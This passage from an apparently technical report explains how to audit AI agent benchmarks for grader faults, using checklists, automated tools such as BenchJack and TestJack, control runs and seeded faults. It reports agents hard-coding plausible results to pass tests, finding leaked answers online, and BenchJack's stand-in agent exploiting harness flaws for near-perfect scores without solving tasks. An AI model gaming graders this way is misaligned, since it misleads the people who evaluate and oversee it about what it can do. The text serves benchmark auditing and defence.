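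Wang, Li and colleagues also describe a swallowed error in MLE-bench, which tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions. One function wraps the scoring of every competition. If scoring fails, the function logs a warning and returns an empty score, which later code does not treat as a failure. They present this as a design flaw and do not attribute any particular wrong result to it.

### Does each verdict depend on the model's work?

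After the searches, the auditor can test whether each check in the grader depends on the model's output. Let g(t, y) be the verdict on task t when the output is y. If g(t, y) is the same for every possible y, the grader is a stub on that task.

Most graders combine several checks, and the test has to cover each one separately. For each check, the auditor should be able to name an output that would fail it. In the worked example, the verdict is `right_item and within_budget`. The verdict as a whole depends on the order, so testing only the whole can miss that every order passes `within_budget`. A wrong item fails `right_item`, but a missing item does not.

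A linter, a program that inspects code without running it, can do part of this. Many linters report inputs that a function never uses, such as both inputs to `within_budget`, and they can also report functions that nothing calls. But a linter might have missed Fetanat's unused `check()`, because HumanEval supplies its tests as text, which a scorer joins to the model's program at run time.

A check can depend on the model's output and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a grader for a task in which the agent lists genes whose activity differs between two groups. Precision should be the share of listed genes that belong on the list. The grader computed it over the true genes only, so wrong genes did not lower precision, even if the agent listed every gene. The verdict changes with the output, and the code neither suppresses errors nor returns a constant, so only someone who knows what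 precision means would notice the mistake.

### What the two main checklists cover

Checklists help readers find some faults they would not think to look for. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks with the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC), which they compiled from 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience. The checklist has 43 items in three parts.

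The ten items on task validity concern the set-up. Developers should state tool versions, watch for interruptions and rate limits, clear old data between tasks, keep the agent away from the answers, and freeze the environment. They should also check the answer key and the set-up, supply an automatic solver, and investigate odd results in trial runs, such as agents failing every easy task.

The 20 items on outcome validity are grouped by grading method, so developers use only those that apply. For text matching, the grader should handle synonyms, negation and replies that list every answer. For models used as judges, developers need evidence of accuracy and consistency. For program tests, the items cover test quality, edge cases and results that vary between runs. For comparisons of final states, the answer key should include every acceptable end state. The grader should also check parts of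 the state that the agent was not supposed to change, which would have exposed the extra orders in the mock shop.

The remaining 13 items concern reporting. They include publishing the data and the harness, estimating the effect of known flaws, giving statistical uncertainty, and comparing results with simple baselines.

Zhu and colleagues used the list to revise CVE-Bench, the hacking benchmark with two false signs of success. While checking the item on end states, they found the log that recorded commands the database never ran. For the item on an automatic solver, they ran mock attacks and found the server that agents could visit directly. They therefore found one of the two main faults by running the harness rather than reading it.

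The second list, the Agent-Eval Checklist, treats the harness as a security problem. Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed past cases in which models had gained undeserved scores, sorted the causes into eight classes of flaw, and turned those into 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups.

| Group | Questions | Classes of flaw | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Agent and grader share an environment; answers are within reach; the grader trusts files that the agent could have written | Does the grading code run outside the agent's machine? |
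| Input handling | 4 | The grader runs the agent's text as code | Does the grader check the format of an answer before using it? |
| Judging model | 5 | The agent's text can influence the judge's instructions | Does the prompt clearly separate the two? |
| Scoring | 5 | Loose text matching | Do crashed tasks stay in the total? |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Gaps in the scoring code | Does the harness call its validation functions, or only define them? |
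| Permissions | 5 | The agent has powers that the task does not require | Can the agent reach only the sites it needs? |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | All eight | Has anyone attacked the whole evaluation, from set-up to score? |

The two lists overlap only on leaked answers and loose text matching. Here are six faults from this and earlier sections, with the closest entries from each list.

| Fault | Closest item in ABC | Closest question in Agent-Eval |
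|---|---|---|
| Tests defined but never called | None | Does the harness call its validation functions? |
| Answer options missing from the prompt | Verify the task set-up | None |
| Missing rating recorded as a 3 | None | Does the judge reply in a fixed format? |
| Unchanged database earns a pass | Make success hard to reach through trivial changes | Does an empty reply score zero? |
| Website redesign breaks a check | Freeze the environment | None |
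| Invented tasks replace a missing file | Verify the task set-up | None |

Agent-Eval started from cases of undeserved success, so it is weak on faults that wrongly lower a model's score. ABC covers faults in both directions, but only at the level of design. A developer could satisfy "verify the task set-up" by carefully checking the real task file and never learn that the harness had loaded the invented one. Neither list has a general item on stubs, leftover mocks or default values, so the text searches are worth running as well.

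Checklist answers are also unreliable when developers answer from memory. A developer who remembers writing a validation function may tick the box for calling it without checking that the code calls it. Recording a file and line number next to each answer makes this mistake less likely.

### BenchJack, step by step

Answering thirty questions for every new benchmark and every revision takes time, so Wang, Li and colleagues built BenchJack, a program that guides a coding agent through the audit. They used Claude Code in their experiments.

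The coding agent first maps the harness by finding the scoring code, the task files, the environment, any judging model and the official command that starts an evaluation. It also records each place where the tested model's output enters the grader. It must list every task with the file that defines it, so that it can link later findings to the tasks they affect.

The coding agent then scans for the eight classes of flaw and marks each as present, absent or uncertain, citing files and lines. It gets leads from several static tools, which examine code without running it. Semgrep searches for patterns using more than 30 rules written for benchmarks, and Bandit looks for risky commands in Python. Other tools inspect the files that set up containers and map where data passes between the agent and the grader. According to BenchJack's instructions, these tools can raise false alarms and are certain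 to miss some flaws. Fixed rules are particularly poor at finding logic errors, so the coding agent has to read the code too.

Written findings are hard to verify, so in the last stage the coding agent tries to confirm the flaws by running the real evaluation and producing a score that anyone can read. It replaces the model with a stand-in written to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The stand-in must run through the official command and a normal scaffold. It may not alter the benchmark beforehand, and it may use only information and actions that a model would have during the test. A second pass checks that the run followed these rules and records only the tasks on which it succeeded.

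Wang, Li and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. The tool reported 219 distinct flaws and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. On the tenth, AgentBench, it succeeded on 300 of 903 tasks.

The evidence for the 219 flaws is weaker than the evidence for the ten runs. The scan records each flaw as unverified, and the last stage needs only one way to get a high score, so many of the 219 were never tested. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A flaw in one of OSWorld's 369 tasks can change the score by at most 0.3 points, while a flaw in the shared grading code can change it by 100.

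The most serious faults were in design. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main route to a high score depended on poor isolation or on trusting results that the agent could have altered. Gaps in scoring logic, which would include a forgotten stub, were common among the 219 faults but contributed to the main route in only one benchmark, MLE-bench. That result is open to dispute because the run downloaded outside data, although BenchJack's instructions forbid cheating by downloading files.

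As with SWE-Lancer's replaceable tests, these runs are not evidence that models have exploited the flaws, or that any published score is wrong.

### Repairing what the audit finds

Wang, Li and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. Almost every repair cut the original attack's success rate to near zero. But when they ran BenchJack again on the repaired versions, it often found another way to exploit them. The exploitable share fell by more than half in only four of the ten benchmarks.

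Those four were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the exploitable share fell below 10% on all of them, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to features of the original designs, such as strong isolation and structured handling of output. In benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the agent and the grader shared too much for a patch to separate them, and large gaps remained after the repairs.

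An auditor who finds a stub can usually replace it in an afternoon. But if the grader runs in the agent's own environment, fixing individual lines is mostly wasted effort, and the developers should move the grader out of that environment.

"Zero" here means that one attacking system found nothing more, though a stronger model or a person might. A repaired grader could also reach zero by rejecting everything, so developers have to confirm that it still accepts correct work.

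### Auditing the passes instead of the harness

BenchJack measures how much of a benchmark can be passed without solving its tasks. TestJack, which wrote new tests for 4,487 passing attempts on coding benchmarks, measures how many of those attempts were wrong. Their results can differ widely on the same benchmark. BenchJack could pass nearly all of SWE-bench Verified without solving any tasks, but Yao and colleagues found fault with only 61 of 805 passing attempts there (7.6%), and those 61 include ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate shortcuts.

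TestJack's auditing model starts with three copies of the project: one with the evaluated model's changes, one with the reference solution and one with no changes. Official tests that pass on the unchanged copy prove nothing about the attempt. The auditing model then breaks the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover.

Next it searches the model's attempt for suspicious code, such as branches that the official tests never run, hard-coded expected values, and stubs hidden behind code that the tests do run. An auditor searches a harness for the same things. Each suspected fault then leads to a new test.

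When a model skips a requirement, the benchmark may be at fault for not stating it. If more than half of the models that passed a task usually skip the requirement, TestJack attributes the omission to the task description and does not count it against them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can excuse models when most of them ignore a requirement that was clear.

TestJack misses some faults because it treats the reference solution as correct. If the description requires something that the reference solution lacks, a correct new test for it fails on the reference solution, and TestJack discards the test.

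The full audit is expensive. Based on costs reported by Yao and colleagues, it came to about $26,000 for 2,931 passes, or roughly $9 each, on the three benchmarks with comparable figures. A cheaper version audits a few attempts at each task and reuses the resulting tests on all the others. It cost $4,037 and found 72% of the faulty attempts that the full audit found. But only 49% of the attempts it rejected were also rejected in the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions, since one disputed requirement can now cause every attempt at a task to be rejected. The cheaper version is better for choosing which passes to examine than for correcting a score.

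### How often auditing models are right

A person reading a harness gets tired and skips lines. An auditing model can read all of it in minutes, but it can miss real faults or report ones that don't exist.

Let p be the share of functions with a fault, R the share of those faults that the auditing model finds, and F the share of sound functions that it wrongly flags. The share of its alarms that are real is then

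pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 functions are faulty, and an auditing model flags 90% of the faulty functions and 5% of the sound ones. It flags about 58 functions, of which 9, or 15%, are faulty. Because faults are rare in most code, even a careful model can produce many false alarms.

Whole benchmark tasks have problems more often than single functions do, and looking for faults in them gives better results. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect the instructions, environment and grading of tasks from 168 benchmarks. They then checked by hand 56 of the problems it rated as major. Of these findings, 73% were fully correct and 91% were at least partly correct.

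Wang, Bianchi and colleagues measured what the method missed by comparing its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed independently. An audit with access to transcripts and test results identified 14 of the 21 problems fully and 3 more in part. On average, an audit that read only the task files flagged only 53% of the major problems that the same system found when it could also see records of runs. Some faults, such as those caused by software that changed after the benchmark's release, are not visible in the code.

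*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether several auditing models do better than one. Its system, BenchGuard, gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings and has it look for contradictions among them. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis problems, several rounds of human review had missed that the instructions asked for molecules in a standard chemical notation while the grader searched for drug names.

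Experts had separately corrected 24 problems in a set of 50 biology tasks. The best single model found 13 of them exactly, and five models together found 20. The audit cost under $15. The five models also produced 272 findings that did not match the experts' corrections, and sorting through those took less than an hour. Some were real problems that the experts had missed. In one task, all five models reported that the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned.

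BenchGuard labels a finding "Confirmed" if the model assigns a probability of 80% or more that the fault is real. The label is misleading because nobody has confirmed the finding yet. Tu and colleagues warn that these probabilities are uncalibrated, so findings rated 80% are not necessarily right 80% of the time, and that an expert still has to judge each finding.

### Lessons from checking research papers

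*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) is a larger test of auditing models. It measures how well they find errors in economics papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and laws. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project had generated 1,000 of these policy evaluation papers with AI, too many to check by hand. They drew up a classification of errors, called CRED, and a benchmark to go with it.

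In early 2025, the first reasoning models found the error in about 30% of papers that each contained one. By February 2026 the best models found it in about five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found it in 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold within a year. An audit that was too unreliable in early 2025 may therefore be well worth running now, and older results, including some of those above, probably understate how well current models can audit.

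The 99% doesn't carry over directly to harness code. It covers kinds of error that the classification lists, and a fault in a harness may be of a kind nobody has listed. It also comes from papers with a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that models detect a smaller share of the errors when a paper contains several, and a neglected harness is likely to have more than one fault. Fetanat's scorer, for example, had at least three. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found the models' confidence scores too unreliable for deciding which papers a person can skip.

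### What to accept from an auditing model

Auditors need to take particular care to find faults that reject correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes tasks in which coding agents rebuild old software. The tasks' developers found 28 faults in their graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and only 2 accepted wrong work. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model. An audit for undeserved passes, such as BenchJack's, would not have looked for most of these faults, so whoever sets up an audit should tell the auditing model to look for both kinds.

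A warning about a possible fault is much more useful if it comes with an example that anyone can run. Zhang and colleagues count a fault as confirmed only after they have run an attempt that the real grader scores incorrectly. They also tested their auditing model on one grader that they had written to be correct and another in which they had planted a fault. This check takes any team little effort, and a model that rejects the correct grader or passes the faulty one is not ready to audit a real harness.

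When a model audits code and finds no faults, that result deserves less trust than a reported fault. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) uses one model to attack mathematical arguments written with the help of another, and treats every objection as a lead to investigate. It also warns that surviving the attack does not certify an argument, since both models may share the same mistaken assumption. The risk is greater if the same model wrote the harness and audits it. A model that wrote code to record a 3 for a missing rating may accept that choice when it audits the code. Using a model from another company reduces this risk, and the results from BenchGuard suggest that different models find different faults.

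## Testing the harness with runs whose result is known

Reading code finds only the faults that the reader recognises. A tester can also give the harness work whose correct score they already know. For example, if an empty reply passes, something is wrong, even if the code looks sensible.

| Run | Expected score | What a different score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0%, apart from tasks where inaction is right | Higher: a verdict stuck at pass, or a default that counts as success |
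| Guess at random among m options | About 1/m | Lower: unreadable replies. Higher: more than one option counts as right |
| List every answer | 0% | Higher: the grader looks for the key anywhere in the reply |
| Reference solution | 100% | Lower: a broken environment, an unstable test or a grader that rejects right work |
| Reference solution with a seeded fault | 0% | Higher: the grader misses that kind of fault |

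### Doing nothing, guessing and listing every answer

A do-nothing agent calls no model, so running it on every task costs almost nothing. Several versions are useful, such as one that returns an empty reply, one that crashes at once, and one that writes only "The task is complete", because each takes a different path through the harness. Somebody should be able to explain every pass, though a pass doesn't always mean the code has a bug. τ-bench's 38% came from tasks in which an unchanged database is the right outcome.

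In a safety test, the do-nothing agent should cause no harm and complete no tasks. The keyword grader shown earlier would instead report a 100% attack success rate for an agent that wrote nothing.

An agent that does nothing can still submit a program if the task's environment already contains one. In one task from TB-Science, a set of scientific computing problems, the agent has to write a function that locates damage on a plate. Zhang and colleagues note that the environment comes with a placeholder that returns the centre of the plate for any input. A grader that checked only whether the function returns a coordinate would pass this placeholder. The official tests reject it because they require an error of at most 2 cm on seven hidden inspections.

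Random guessing tests how the harness parses replies. GPQA-Diamond has 198 science questions with four options each, so a guesser should score 25% on average, and 95% of runs should fall between about 19% and 31%. If guesses sent as single letters score about 25% and guesses sent as "I choose B" score 0%, the harness can't parse sentences. This test would have exposed the pronoun bug in Gringras's scorer. Smaller faults take more guesses to detect. If the harness fails to parse a fifth of the replies, the expected score is 20%, which a single run could also produce by chance. Averaging twenty runs takes very little compute and narrows the 95% range to about 24–26%.

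To check for a scrambled answer key in a four-option test, the tester should find the text of each correct option in the prompt and submit the letter beside it. Submitting the reference answers may miss the error, because if the harness converts the stored answers to the wrong letters and the tester submits those same letters, they will all be marked correct. Random guessing will miss it too, since a guesser has a one-in-four chance of matching any key.

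An agent that replies "A, B, C, D" to every multiple-choice question should score 0%. A score near 25% means the harness picks one letter from the list, and a score near 100% means it accepts any reply that contains the correct letter.

### Running the reference solution

Running a task's reference solution tests the environment as well as the grader. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench tasks in their own environment. Twenty-two failed the official tests, ten produced no verdict, and one task's environment did not build. The researchers attributed these failures to their set-up and excluded the 33 tasks. A model tested in that set-up would probably have failed many of them too, and without the reference runs, those failures would have been attributed to the model.

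One run per task is not enough if some tests are unstable. Zhang and colleagues ran each solution three times on SWE-bench Verified. The official fixes passed every time on all 140 tasks, but on two tasks the verdicts on wrong patches changed between runs, so it is worth repeating wrong solutions as well. Three runs can still miss mild instability, because a test that fails a correct solution one time in ten will pass it three times in a row 73% of the time.

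Running both the do-nothing agent and the reference solution on every task finds any grader that always returns the same verdict, because that verdict must be wrong for one of the two, unless doing nothing is the right answer. The two runs are therefore a good way to catch a forgotten stub, though they can miss one that replaces only part of a grader.

### Seeded faults

The mock shop in the previous section had a budget check that always passed. If the developer had fixed only the shop's other faults, an agent that buys nothing would fail and the reference order would pass, so nobody would notice the faulty budget check. To find it, the tester has to submit the reference solution with one deliberate fault, in this case an order for the right item that exceeds the budget.

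Zhang and colleagues also test whether the seeded faults cover the whole grader. They delete one check from the grader and run all the solutions again. If no verdict changes, no seeded fault tests that check.

Software engineers call the use of seeded faults mutation testing. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied it to RTLLM v2.0, a benchmark in which models design digital circuits. Its program made small changes to each reference design, such as reversing a comparison or inverting an output, and counted how many the benchmark's own tests caught. Of the 50 reference designs, 46 passed their tests unaltered. For 72% of those 46, the tests caught fewer than 95% of the changes. For three designs they caught none, and for two of these the missed changes included an inverted main output. Another reference design failed its own tests before it was changed.

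Bhadra's checker had similar bugs. If the hidden tests were missing, every altered design failed with the same set-up error, and the checker counted each failure as a caught fault. For one circuit it reported catching 11 out of 11 faults without running a single test. The repaired checker runs the unaltered reference first and stops if the reference fails.

The checker also skipped 72 changes that Bhadra had judged to have no effect on the circuit's behaviour. When he ran the tests on those changes, they caught 36, so those 36 did have an effect. Bhadra had first reported that the tests for all 60 design tasks in his benchmark caught at least 95% of seeded faults. After these and other corrections, the tests for 46 of the 60 tasks reached that level.

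Some changes to a reference solution leave it correct, and a tester who counts them as faults will wrongly blame the grader for accepting them. Zhang and colleagues cut or corrupted the reference solutions of the remaining 33 Terminal-Bench tasks in 133 ways, and the official tests accepted 44 of the results, or 33%. They inspected these 44 by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement of the task. Some had lost only a line that printed a message. If all 89 rejected solutions were wrong, the tests accepted 10 of 99 wrong solutions, or 10%.

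Even carefully written tests can pass incomplete solutions. Zhang and colleagues considered DeepSWE's hand-written tests the strongest they examined. But when they removed one block of changes at a time from the official solutions, on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete version still got full marks.

A small set of seeded solutions gives only a rough estimate of a grader's false pass rate. If a grader rejects 17 of 20 seeded wrong solutions, its false pass rate is 3/20, or 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 36%. Suppose the same grader never rejects correct work and reports a score of 50% for a model. The correction formula in the first section gives a true score of 41%, but the interval allows scores from 22% to 47%. With 30 false passes among 200 seeded solutions, the interval for the false pass rate would narrow to 11–21%. Both calculations assume that the model's mistakes resemble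 the seeded ones, which are usually small slips in otherwise good work.

Developers can also tune tests to the seeded faults. Bhadra had revised ten sets of tests to reach the 95% threshold, and seven of them fell below it once he had corrected the checker. The procedure in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) guards against this by hiding the faulty code from whoever writes the tests. If the tests miss a fault, the test writer is told only which requirement it breaks, what triggers it and what goes wrong. The test writer also reviews a solution written independently of the tests, and the tests have to agree with that review. This can expose tests that accept only the reference solution's approach.

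### ProgramBench's rule for keeping a test

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these controls when creating its tests. An agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The benchmark has 200 such programs and 248,853 tests, and a language model wrote most of the tests. A test stays in the benchmark only if the original program passes it every time and a dummy program fails it.

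The second condition removes tests like this one:

```
result = run(program, "--help")
assert result.exit_code == 0
```

Any program that starts and exits normally passes, whether or not it prints any help.

While writing the tests, the model also got feedback from runs of the real and dummy programs and from a linter that flagged weak tests, such as those that ignored errors. The feedback cut the share of tests that the dummy passed from 18.5% to 3.7% on average, and the final rule discarded any that the dummy still passed. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 points lower on tests written with the feedback than on tests written without it. Their ranking stayed the same, so comparing the models would not have revealed that the weaker tests were too easy.

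*ProgramGym* (2026) states a similar rule as a formula. If P is the real program and D the dummy, a test t stays when

t(P) = pass, t₁(P) = t₂(P), t(D) = fail and L(t) = ∅

where t₁ and t₂ are two separate runs of the test and L(t) is the set of weak assertions that a linter finds in it.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a later set of 50 tasks, keeps ProgramBench's rule but adds more checks. Vetto audited the original tasks and found duplicated tests, ways to exploit the scoring, and problems with fairness and the quality of the environments. Vetto is promoting its own method of building tasks, so it is not a neutral critic, but the rule clearly can't catch some of these problems.

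The rule applies to each test separately, so it keeps every copy of a good test. If 30 of a program's 100 tests check the same help message, an agent that reproduces the message gets 30% of the partial score. Vetto uses up to 15 separate attempts to write tests for each program, then removes duplicate tests.

The rule also doesn't detect unfair tests, because the real program passes a test of an obscure feature as easily as any other. Yang and colleagues looked for tests of undocumented options in all 200 tasks and found none. Vetto uses judging models and human reviewers to look for unfair tests, and other agents to attack the scoring.

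### How many tasks to check by hand

A computer can run these controls on every task. People who read prompts, transcripts or grading code usually have time for only a sample. If a share f of the tasks is faulty, the chance that a random sample of k tasks contains at least one faulty task is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the tasks have a stubbed grader, a random sample of 59 tasks has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of including at least one of them. If the fault affects only 1% of tasks, the same chance requires a sample of 299. The required sample size is roughly 3/f, where f is the fraction of tasks with the fault.

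The formula assumes a large benchmark. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and five are faulty, reading 45 is enough. The formula also assumes the reader recognises a fault on sight. A reader who misses half the faults has only a 78% chance of finding a fault among the 59 tasks.

If a tester finds no faults in 59 tasks, the share of faulty tasks is probably below 5%, but a fault in 4% of tasks can still change the order of a close leaderboard. The sample also has to be random, because the first 59 tasks in a file may all use the same grader while the stub is in another. If a benchmark has several graders, the tester should take a separate sample for each.

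### Reading transcripts

Control runs use artificial work, so they can miss behaviour in real models that nobody thought to simulate. Kapoor and colleagues therefore reviewed transcripts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose runs cost about $40,000 in total. They used Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce that uses language models to search transcripts for behaviour the user describes. One analysis searched 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for six things, including shortcuts, failed tool calls and broken environments. The researchers then read a sample of the flagged transcripts. This let them estimate how often the flags were wrong, but not how many problems Docent missed.

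On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the reference answer online in eight known cases. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

The transcripts also showed that agents received conflicting instructions. AssistantBench's instructions are to return a blank answer if the agent can't find the information, but those in HAL's scaffold were to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Some agents explained in the answer field why they were abstaining, and the harness graded the explanation as an answer.

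The most serious problem was in an agent from τ-bench's official code. The agent shows the model worked examples before each task, and some of them came from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues withdrew this agent's results but kept τ-bench and reported scores for their general-purpose agent. They had already paid for the runs when they found the leak, and reading a few complete prompts beforehand might have saved the money.

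In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacles didn't necessarily cause those failures, since agents often recover from problems, and on two of the three benchmarks even successful runs nearly always included a failed tool call. To estimate how many failures the obstacles caused, a tester would have to remove them and run the tasks again.

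*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and sorts them into real failures, grader mistakes, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to decide. The last category is useful because reviewers don't have to guess. A tester who wants both error rates has to sample passes too, because reading only failures won't reveal runs that were wrongly passed.

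Models that review transcripts often disagree. Before Yang and colleagues cut off internet access in ProgramBench, they had nine judging models check whether agents had cheated. For the three agents that cheated most, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks. One agent had read the source code of software libraries stored on its machine. Five judges called this cheating. The other four did not, because the libraries were not the program that the agent had to rebuild. More judges would not have settled the question, because the rules did not make clear whether this was allowed.

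Two reviews can also reach similar totals while flagging different tasks. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automated review flagged 200 tasks as broken and human reviewers flagged 249. The totals don't show how much the two lists overlap, so together they could contain anywhere from 249 to 449 different tasks.

### Faults that the controls miss

Controls tend to be short and tidy, so they can miss a fault that affects only one style of reply. Bhadra first tested seven models with a limit of 4,096 output tokens. Three used up the limit and returned no readable code on up to 22 of the 60 tasks. With a limit of 16,384, one model rose from 28 solved tasks to 43 and from fifth place to first, while the scores of models that had never reached the limit changed little. The second run also used an improved parser, and the providers may have updated the models between runs, so the limit may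 not explain the whole difference. Neither a do-nothing agent nor a reference solution would have come near 4,096 tokens. A tester can cover more styles by submitting each reference answer in several forms, such as on its own, after long reasoning, and after a rejected first attempt.

Other faults appear only when a capable model tries a shortcut. A do-nothing agent never visits CVE-Bench's open server, and a reference solution doesn't search the web for a leaked answer. CORE-Bench's narrow tolerances also went unnoticed while agents were weak. To find these faults, testers need to read transcripts from the strongest model they can get, and repeat the check when a stronger one comes out.

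Running the reference solution bypasses the prompt, so it did not reveal Fetanat's missing function names. It also bypasses the connection to the model. To test the whole path, a tester can run a familiar model and compare the result with a published score. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different providers and found rate-limit errors, empty replies and replies cut off before the stated limit. With one provider, a model scored the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached it correctly. A tester could notice such a fault by comparing the lowest and highest settings on a few dozen hard questions, without knowing the right score for either.

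Comparing a harness's score with a published one won't reveal small faults. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperature settings with one model on GPQA-Diamond, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance. The published score may also come from a harness with the same fault.

### What to run first and when to repeat it

The cheap checks should come first, because a fault they find would waste the money spent on the later ones.

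| Order | Check | Main cost | Repeat after a change to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do nothing, guess, and list every answer, on all tasks | Computer time | Any part of the harness |
| 2 | Reference solution on all tasks, three times | Computer time | The harness, environment or dependencies |
| 3 | Seeded faults | Time to write them | The grader or its tests |
| 4 | Pilot with a familiar model, reading full prompts and replies | A few model runs | The model, provider, interface or scaffold |
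| 5 | Random sample of passes and failures from the full run | The full run and reading time | Anything that leads to a new published score |

A pilot on ten tasks is cheap compared with a full evaluation. On HAL, the average cost of one full evaluation ranged from $13 for the cheapest benchmark to over $450 for the most expensive, and Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running one model on the most expensive benchmark would have cost about $20,000.

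Developers can automate the first three checks so that they run after every change:

```
for task in tasks:
    if not task.inaction_is_right:
        expect(grade(task, nothing) == "fail")
    repeat 3 times:
        expect(grade(task, task.reference) == "pass")
    for wrong in task.seeded_faults:
        expect(grade(task, wrong) == "fail")
```

The grader has to return something other than "fail" when it can't run. Otherwise a grader that crashes on everything gets full marks on the first and last checks, as Bhadra's checker did when its tests were missing.

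Results can change even if the tester doesn't change the harness. Kapoor and colleagues report that several scaffolds broke when OpenAI removed a setting from its interface for two models, and that some providers replaced a model behind the same name without notice. The choice of interface can affect scores as much as the choice of model. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. The pilot is therefore worth repeating before each new round of testing.

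It also helps to store a fingerprint of the code, tests and reference solutions with the result of each control run. Bhadra added fingerprints and a program that looks for outdated certificates only after certifying his tests, so the program could not confirm that the existing certificate matched the current files.

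## How often published results have been affected

Nobody has measured what share of published AI scores are wrong because of a harness fault. Existing counts measure four different things, and people often quote one as if it were another.

| Quantity | What it counts | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed benchmarks | Benchmarks with at least one fault, however small | SWE-Lancer, whose tests an agent could replace |
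| Flawed tasks | Single tasks that are broken or unfairly graded | 13 of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks |
| Changed scores | Scores that came out differently once somebody repaired the fault and regraded or reran the test | Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench |
| Corrected scores | Published scores that the publisher replaced | IQuest-Coder-V1, from 81.4% to 76.2% |

Benchmarks can have many flaws even if every published score is right. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, but we can infer little from that count about the scores models had already earned on them.

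### Seven of ten popular benchmarks

The best-known count of flawed benchmarks comes from the checklist paper by Zhu and colleagues, who assessed ten agent benchmarks. Seven had a flaw in task validity, and seven had a flaw in outcome validity. None met every reporting item, and eight were reported without mention of weaknesses in their design or code.

To choose the ten, the researchers first listed 78 benchmarks that eight large AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won awards at academic conferences. They classed 25 of these as agent benchmarks and shortlisted 17. They then picked ten of those with open code, favoring popular ones and making sure to cover every type of capability.

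Seven out of ten would be a rough estimate even if the ten benchmarks had been a random sample, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 93%. These benchmarks were also unusually likely to fail this checklist, because Zhu and colleagues wrote some of its items after studying known faults in KernelBench, τ-bench and SWE-bench, and then applied the items to those same benchmarks. The result confirms that well-known benchmarks had serious faults, but we can't use it to predict how common such faults will be in other benchmarks.

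The faults also varied in size. Zhu and colleagues estimated the new ones by experiment, and the results range from 1.4 points on WebArena to a possible 100 on SWE-Lancer. The count of affected benchmarks does not reflect this range, because each benchmark adds one however large its fault is.

The eight benchmarks that did not acknowledge their weaknesses may matter most to readers. A known fault does less harm if developers publish an estimate of its effect. Zhu and colleagues cite BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, as an example of good reporting, although it did not satisfy every item either.

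### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI has counted flawed tasks in two benchmarks that it had recommended. The first was SWE-bench Verified, a 500-bug set that OpenAI helped create in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks (27.6%) that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised.

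The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks they examined (59.4%), or 16.4% of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The true share of the benchmark with serious faults could be higher, because the reviewers did not examine the other 362 tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
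| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In a task from the first group, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. If a model fixes the bug with a function of any other name, the import fails and so do the tests. In a task from the second group, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once. The task describes one of them, but the tests check all three.

These faults are in the test code, though adding a sentence to the prompt could fix many of them just as well. They are like the missing function names in MBPP. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions a forgotten stub.

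The audit left out the tasks that o3 passed, where tests that accept wrong solutions are more likely to be found. A task that o3 keeps failing may have tests that reject correct solutions. The February figure is therefore mainly a count of unfair rejections.

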